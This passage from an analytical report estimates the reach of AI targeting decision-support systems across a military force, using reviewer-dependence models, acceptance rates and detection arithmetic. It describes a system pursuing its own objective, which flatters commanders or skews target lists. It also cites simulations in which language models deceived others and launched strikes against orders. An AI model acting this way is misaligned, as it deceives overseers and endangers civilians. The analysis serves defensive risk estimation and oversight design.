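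Some features of military work should lower the estimate further. The most useful is probably a sensor whose data do not pass through the suspect system. Suppose such a sensor exposes four in five of the hard-to-check errors, and the officer rejects every entry it contradicts. Her acceptance rate for those errors would then fall from 60 to 12 per cent. Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI monitoring hotel cameras lost track of a man who left by a side exit. A separate sensor suggested he had gone, so an analyst rewound the footage and found him.

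A second screen doesn't help if the same software supplies the information on both. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, the lawyer and the commander weigh civilian harm using an estimate from the system that ranked the target.

Staff who know the area may recognise a farmer's lorry that the software classifies as a launcher. But to correct the error, they have to trust their own knowledge over the screen. According to Talbert, the Patriot crews in 2003 trusted the automated classification even though human observations contradicted it.

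Orders and law offer another protection, because an officer can refuse to fire on a hospital or across a boundary without working out whether the entry is true. But they only stop recommendations that are unlawful or forbidden as written, and a false entry that describes a farmhouse as a command post may look lawful.

Discovering one error may also make staff distrust everything else from the system, which would limit the total damage as well as the acceptance rate. But staff may not discover the error, or they may take it for an ordinary fault, correct that entry and keep using the queue.

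### Malfunction, intrusion and a system with its own objective

*Ordinary malfunction* includes misread images, failed sensors and outdated records. The existing experiments are most useful for this category because these errors don't serve anyone's purpose. A force would get a better figure by seeding copies of its own system's past mistakes, which would reproduce their actual mix of easy and hard cases. There is a fair amount of evidence from medicine and aviation on how often people accept such mistakes, but little from armed forces.

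The force also needs to know how often the system errs, which can vary greatly between models. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises with three language models that are now outdated. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. No officer reviewed these choices, so the results show how often the models made bad recommendations but not how many of them people would accept.

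For an *outside intruder*, a cautious estimate would start from the highest acceptance rate among the errors he could plausibly produce, then reduce it to account for independent sources he does not control. There is little public evidence. Talbert cites open-source accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert, in which decoy artillery drew strikes away from real weapons and the deceived side lost about half its force. These accounts suggest that armed forces practise deceiving an enemy's targeting, but they describe no break-in to a decision-support system and don't give the share of decoys that staff recognised. Exercise staff could collect better data by having a red team, which plays the enemy, choose seeded errors for a particular purpose, then comparing their acceptance rate with that of randomly chosen errors.

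A *system with its own objective* is the hardest case, because the objective may affect everything the system produces, including the order of the list and the reasons it gives. Its recommendations need not be false. A system that has learned to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm could fill the queue with real launchers and leave out more important targets. Another possibility in Rosen and Anderson-Samways' memo is a system that tells commanders what they want to hear, for instance by understating civilian harm. To measure such influence, a force would have to compare whole shifts with and without the system, or compare the system's list with one that analysts made independently.

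Simulations provide some evidence that language models can act against instructions in military settings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises work by Xu and colleagues on 12 models. In simulated crises, models deceived others without being told to, and some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. But these models could act directly, whereas a decision-support system would first need a person to accept its recommendation.

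The closest evidence on that step comes from Sabour and colleagues' advisers and Salvi and colleagues' chatbots, which researchers had given hidden aims. The participants were members of the public choosing books or answering hypothetical questions. None of these studies measured how often trained military staff, with independent sensors and standing orders, would follow a system pursuing its own objective.

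## How can the reach of one system across a force be estimated?

Without such a measurement, a force could still estimate how far a system's influence extends by combining figures that are easier to obtain. For each recipient, it needs four:

- *n*, the number of recommendations the recipient receives in a given period
- *c*, the causal effect of each recommendation on the recipient's decision
- *s*, the probability that later reviewers let the resulting decision through
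- *f*, the number of units that each decision commits

Multiplying the four gives the system's reach through one recipient, and adding up the recipients gives its reach across the force:

indirect reach = sum over all recipients of *n* × *c* × *s* × *f*

Researchers already study each of these parts, but the formula is a construction from them and not an established military metric.

Suppose 30 headquarters share the targeting system, and each has an officer who receives ten entries a night. Like the artillery officer, she fires on 80 per cent of them and would have fired on 50 per cent without the system. A brigade staff officer checks every order and approves nine in ten. The average order commits two of the headquarters' four batteries. A "battery mission" means one battery firing on one target.

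| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 30 × 10 | 300 |
| Decisions that the system changed | 300 × 0.3 | 90 |
| Orders that passed the brigade check | 90 × 0.9 | 81 |
| Battery missions | 81 × 2 | 162 |

If the force counted every order that followed a recommendation, it would get 432 battery missions.

The table assumes that the brigade passes 90 per cent of orders whether or not the queue supports them. If it passes only 70 per cent of unsupported orders, a recommendation also makes an order more likely to pass. The probability of a strike is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 with a recommendation and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 without one. Each recommendation adds 0.37 strikes instead of 0.27, and the total rises from 81 strikes to 111.

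Using one average effect for the whole force can also give the wrong total. The abstract of the Israeli targeting experiments, quoted on Schneier on Security, says trust in military AI varies between individuals, and trust probably varies with workload too. If a quiet headquarters receives 10 entries with an effect of 0.1 and a busy one receives 90 with an effect of 0.5, the system changes 46 decisions. Multiplying the 100 entries by the two headquarters' average effect of 0.3 would give only 30.

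### When one reviewer relies on another

The probability of passing later reviewers is hard to estimate because reviewers influence each other. Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have the same problem when one operator checks another's work. Their best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The chance that one person makes a mistake and another misses it is the square of their error rate if both have the same rate and work independently, a situation Swain and Guttmann call "most unusual".

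THERP instead offers five levels of dependence, each with its own equation. To apply them to targeting, let *N* be the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer would approve when working alone. An analyst reviews each recommendation, and a commander then reviews those the analyst approves. The table shows how many of 100 wrong recommendations both reviewers approve, if they have the same *N* and none of the strikes would otherwise have happened.

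| Dependence | Commander's approval rate after the analyst approves | Pass both at *N* = 0.08 | Pass both at *N* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.6 | 12.3 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) ÷ 20 | 1.0 | 13.4 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) ÷ 7 | 1.7 | 15.5 |
| High | (1 + *N*) ÷ 2 | 4.3 | 23.6 |
| Complete | 1 | 8.0 | 35.0 |

The 8 per cent figure is the approximate rate for West Point cadets after wrong AI advice, and the 35 per cent figure is the rate at which physicians in the dermatology study gave up correct answers. The two rates come from different tasks and have different denominators, so the columns are separate scenarios, not the ends of one measured scale.

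Dependence multiplies wrong strikes most when the reviewers are careful. Going from zero to high dependence multiplies them by nearly seven at 8 per cent, but by less than two at 35 per cent. This is because careful reviewers gain a lot from an independent second check, and dependence removes much of that gain.

High dependence also makes it less useful to choose a better second reviewer. A commander who would approve 2 per cent of wrong recommendations when reviewing alone (*N* in the commander's equation) will approve 51 per cent of those the analyst has already approved. For a commander whose *N* is 8 per cent, the figure is 54 per cent. Adding a third reviewer at the same level of dependence would reduce the 4.3 wrong strikes to 2.3, while three independent reviewers would reduce them to about 0.05.

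Dependence between reviewers also lets more correct recommendations through. If each reviewer alone would approve 80 per cent of good targets, two independent reviewers would both approve 64 per cent, and two highly dependent ones would both approve 72 per cent. Dependence therefore increases a system's reach whether its advice is right or wrong.

### Which level of dependence applies?

Swain and Guttmann advise analysts to assume more dependence when two people are similar in status, training and responsibility, or when their tasks are close together in time and place. An analyst who is unsure between two levels should use the higher one. They consider complete dependence between two people unusual, and zero dependence even more unusual.

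In Israel's targeting process, an intelligence analyst vets the software's recommendations and a senior officer adds the approved ones to the target bank, according to the NZ Herald. The officer and the analyst ask much the same question, which suggests high dependence. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that military lawyers must also sign off every target, even when there are hundreds in a day. A lawyer has different training and asks a different question, which should reduce dependence. But she may still depend completely on the analyst to judge whether the lorry is a launcher.

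The equations have a weak empirical basis. Swain and Guttmann chose steps of about 5, 15 and 50 per cent of the way from independence to certainty because these gave believable answers, and called the values interim. They had tried 25, 50 and 75 per cent, but then even low dependence gave results too far from independence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that engineers have used the equations unchanged for more than four decades.

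Yang and Park estimated the dependence between eight pairs of actions by student operators who were starting up a simulated reactor. The results ranged from 20 to 100 per cent, so 50 per cent is not unreasonable. But for each pair, both actions failed in only one or two of the 12 to 16 trials, and the actions were steps in one student's work rather than reviews by two people. Yang and Park also had to take the error rate for independent actions from another method. The NRC, the nuclear regulator, has since developed a dependency model based on how a first failure changes the context of later actions, such as what the next person knows or how much time is left.

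Yang and Park's version of the equations would let a force measure dependence on a continuous scale instead of choosing a level. If *d* is the degree of dependence, the commander's approval rate after the analyst has approved is *d* + (1 − *d*)*N*. Rearranged, this gives:

*d* = (rate after the analyst approves − *N*) ÷ (1 − *N*)

Suppose commanders in an exercise approve 20 per cent of all seeded errors when they review them alone, and 55 per cent of those that an analyst has already approved. The degree of dependence is (0.55 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or about 44 per cent.

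Some of that 44 per cent may have nothing to do with the analyst's influence. In the earlier mix of errors, half easy and half hard, every reviewer approves 32.5 per cent overall. About 18 in 100 errors will pass two reviewers, even if neither learns of the other's decisions, because both tend to miss the same hard cases. If their approvals were independent, only about 11 in 100 would pass, which is the square of the 32.5 per cent rate. The equation would give a dependence of 34 per cent for these reviewers.

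Swain and Guttmann recognise both causes but do not separate them in practice. A force needs to, because the remedies differ. Hiding the analyst's approval from the commander would reduce the analyst's influence, but if the image is blurred, the commander needs another source of information. Exercise staff could separate the two causes by showing commanders the same seeded errors and randomly choosing whether to reveal that the analyst approved them. The difference in approval rates between the two conditions is reviewer dependence in the strict sense.

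### Do two people catch more automation errors than one?

In one experiment, Skitka had 48 students do the simulated flight task alone and another 96 do it in pairs, all with the same error-prone aid as in her other experiment. In each pair, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed every button. The co-pilot helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems.

On average, the crews followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54 per cent) and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. A second person made no significant difference to either figure. In their journal article on crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick likewise report that teams and people working alone were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

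The experiment was large enough to rule out independent checking. If both members of a pair had independently caught 46 per cent of the wrong instructions, the pairs would have followed only about 1.8 of the six. That drop of 1.5 is roughly four times the standard error of the comparison, so Skitka would almost certainly have detected it. If the two members' checks had been highly dependent, the pairs would have followed about 2.5, and the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting that smaller drop. The result is therefore compatible with either high dependence or a second person who was no help.

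The implications for a headquarters are less clear. The co-pilots had no formal decision to make and could only speak up, while a lawyer or commander has to sign. They were also students with other work to do, although the other work may be realistic. A parallel NASA study used professional pilots but had no solo group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the second pilot helped.

Training made more difference than adding a second person. Students who learned about automation bias and its two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary instructions. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to the display helped significantly. The training had no significant effect on missed events.

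### How many strikes happen before someone reports the problem?

So far, the estimate assumes that the system keeps running, but someone may notice the problem and have it shut down. Suppose wrong recommendations arrive one at a time. People act on each with probability *a* and report it with probability *r*, and the force stops the system at the first report. On average, it takes 1/*r* wrong recommendations to get the first report. Since people act on a share *a* of these, the expected number of wrong strikes is *a*/*r*. This includes any strike that results from the reported recommendation, if someone reports it only after the shells have landed.

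If two highly dependent reviewers would each approve 35 per cent of wrong recommendations when working alone, *a* is about 0.24. If *r* is 0.05, the force can expect an average of 4.7 wrong strikes before the system stops, but the actual number could be very different. If nobody both acts on and reports the same recommendation, there is a 17 per cent chance of no wrong strikes and a 15 per cent chance of ten or more.

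In this example, reviewers stop 76 of every 100 wrong recommendations but report only five, because most of the ones they reject look like the ordinary false detections they see every day. For the same reason, one report might not persuade anyone to switch the system off. If the force waits for three reports, the expected number of wrong strikes triples to about 14, as long as wrong recommendations keep coming. If another 40 wrong recommendations arrive while staff trace the fault, about nine more wrong strikes will follow.

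The limit of *a*/*r* holds only if the force has time to react between recommendations. When one system serves many cells, it can send a wrong entry to all of them at once, and every cell may decide before the first report reaches anyone who can stop the system. The table shows the expected number of wrong strikes from at most 100 wrong recommendations, with *r* = 0.05 and high dependence between two reviewers.

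| Cells that receive a wrong entry at the same time | Wrong strikes at *N* = 0.08 | Wrong strikes at *N* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 12.7 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 23.6 |

With batches of *m* cells, the expected number is *a* × *m* ÷ (1 − (1 − *r*)^*m*), minus about half a per cent because there are only 100 cells. If *m* is much smaller than 1/*r*, which is 20 here, this is close to *a*/*r*. If *m* is much larger, it is close to *a* × *m*, and reporting makes almost no difference. With all 100 cells in one batch, somebody will almost certainly report the problem, but only after all the orders have gone out.

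An ordinary fault may appear in one cell after another as each meets the conditions that trigger it. An intruder who controls the shared system can choose to act in every cell at once, so a cautious estimate for an intrusion should assume that detection does not reduce the system's reach. A force could regain some of the benefit of detection by running different versions of the software in different cells, or by updating a few cells before the rest.

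### From orders to batteries

The high-dependence scenario at 35 per cent gives about 24 strike orders. These produce about 24 battery missions if each order commits one battery, or about 95 if each commits all four. The number of different batteries that fire also depends on who received the recommendations. If they went to 100 officers, each commanding a separate group of four batteries, up to 95 of the 400 batteries would fire on false targets. If they all went to one officer over several weeks, she would give the same 24 orders but use at most four batteries.

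A force should therefore report both the number of missions and the number of distinct units. The number of units is usually smaller, even on a single night. If the artillery officer gives three extra orders and each goes to one of her four batteries at random, the expected number of different batteries is 4 × (1 − (3/4)³), or about 2.3.

The total can be too high when several people handle the same recommendation. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all act on a recommendation that leads to one strike, adding up the system's reach through each of them would count that strike three times. To avoid this, the force should assign each recommendation to the first person who decides on it and treat everyone who handles it afterwards as a reviewer.

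Two officers may also command the same guns. If a day officer and her deputy both control the four batteries, the system can reach four batteries through them, not eight. If the same false target appears in both queues and each officer has an independent 35 per cent chance of following it, the chance that at least one orders a strike is 58 per cent, not 70 per cent. A second order counts as another mission only if the guns fire twice.

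The system may have direct reach over some of the units the officer commands. Suppose it can send out six reconnaissance drones with its own permissions, and she can command four of those drones as well as her four batteries. The system directly reaches six units and the officer commands eight, but together they cover only ten, because four drones are in both counts. The simplest way to avoid double counting is to list every unit and mission once, and note beside each one all the ways the system could have reached the unit or caused the mission.

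The formula's *n* counts only what the recipient sees, so it excludes strikes that never happen because the system left a target out. The force would have to estimate these separately.

### More nominations, more strikes

A system's reach can grow even if people become no more willing to accept its recommendations. In the comparison Shereshevsky draws from his work with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University, *n* rises from 100 targets a year with human analysts to 50 a day with an AI system, a factor of about 180. If the other three inputs did not change, reach would grow by the same factor.

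Shereshevsky does not make this formula's assumption that acceptance is constant. He leaves open whether states in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without these systems or would attack as many targets as their staff could find.

Shereshevsky and Shany consider a stricter rule on civilian harm for strikes that rely on decision-support systems, to restore some of the restraint that faster target nomination removes. Such strikes could be presumed illegal above a fixed level of expected civilian harm, or permitted only against high-value targets. Either rule would lower *s*, the share of decisions that get through review. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value target" would be hard to define, and that defenders might respond by placing more of their forces among civilians.

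Staff numbers used to limit nominations, but this limit has loosened. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had required 2,000 in 2003. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says AI seems to have enabled the US to carry out precision strikes in the war with Iran faster than at any time in its modern history. The US struck more than 3,000 targets in the opening days, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support*.

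These figures do not show that 20 people can review targets as carefully as 2,000. If 20 people each work eight hours and share 5,000 nominations, they have less than two minutes for each, even if each is reviewed only once. They may check less and accept more wrong recommendations, or they may reject everything they have no time to check. In either case, the acceptance rate would change as volume grew.

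Munitions and aircraft also limit how many of the nominated targets a force can strike. Suppose a force can carry out 400 strikes a day, and its staff approve 800 of the 1,000 targets that the system nominates. The force will strike 400 of them, and would still strike 400 if the system nominated twice as many. But the system may still determine which 400 it strikes. If planners would have chosen 400 different targets without the system, then it has changed the target of every strike, though the number of strikes is the same.

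If the force has only enough munitions to strike 400 of its 800 approved targets, the order in which it attacks them matters. Suppose 24 of the 800 are false. If the force picks 400 at random, it will strike about 12 false targets. If it follows the system's ranking and the false targets are at the top, it will strike all 24. A shortage of munitions therefore protects the force from an intruder only if someone other than the intruder sets the priorities.

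Forces can also build a stock of targets before a war. Hvylya's *Israel gives AI more autonomy in target generation*, which relays a report in The Economist, describes an Israeli bank of thousands of Iranian targets, each already matched with munitions. The number of nominations on the first day of a war is then a poor guide to how many targets the force can strike that day. Errors from months of earlier work could all take effect within hours.

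### Which input matters most?

A force can find which input has the most effect by starting from a central case and changing one input at a time. In the central case, 100 cells each receive one wrong recommendation at the same moment. Each cell has two moderately dependent reviewers, either of whom would approve 20 per cent of wrong recommendations when working alone. If each order commits two batteries, the 100 recommendations lead on average to 6.3 orders, or 12.6 battery missions.

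| Input | Values tried | Battery missions | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer's own approval rate | 8% to 35% | 3.4 to 31 | 9 |
| Delivery | One at a time (with *r* = 0.05) or all at once | 2.5 to 12.6 | 5 |
| Batteries per order | 1 to 4 | 6.3 to 25 | 4 |
| Reviewer dependence | Zero to high | 8 to 24 | 3 |

The approval rate matters most here, partly because it affects both reviewers and partly because so little is known about it that its range has to be wide. A force with results from its own seeded errors could use a narrower range, and another input might then matter more. For example, if careful reviewers have an approval rate of 8 per cent, going from zero to high dependence multiplies the result by almost seven, a larger effect than changing the number of batteries can have.

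Dependence can raise or lower the probability that a system fails. Swain and Guttmann analyzed a system of three valves in which the third valve and at least one of the other two had to function. In one case, assuming high dependence instead of none raised the probability of failure from 0.011 to 0.014. In another, where the operator was more likely to make a mistake on the third valve, the same assumption lowered it from 0.051 to 0.038. They conclude that analysts have no convenient way to tell in advance whether dependence will matter, so they should calculate its effect each time.

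The table leaves out the number of recommendations because the result is proportional to it. For a system in ordinary use, this number could outweigh everything else, as it does in Shereshevsky and Shany's comparison. If the system is compromised, the intruder chooses the number, up to the point where the staff would find it suspicious.

A force could report the result for the 100 wrong recommendations as follows:

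If 100 cells each receive one wrong recommendation at the same moment, we expect 0.6 to 24 strikes that would not otherwise have happened. This assumes that two people must approve each strike, that each, deciding alone, would approve 8 to 35 per cent of wrong recommendations, and that the dependence between their decisions ranges from zero to high. If each order goes to one to four batteries, the strikes would involve 0.6 to 95 battery missions. We also assume that no one can stop the system in time and that there are enough munitions for every approved strike.

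Nobody knows how likely the ends of this range are, so it is not a confidence interval, and the true figure could lie outside it. In the Israeli experiments, personnel were especially reluctant to approve an AI system's strikes when many civilians were at risk, so their approval rate for such targets might be below 8 per cent. At 4 per cent, even highly dependent reviewers would let through only about two of the 100. If an intruder sent only errors that reviewers approve 60 per cent of the time, the reviewers would let through 48.
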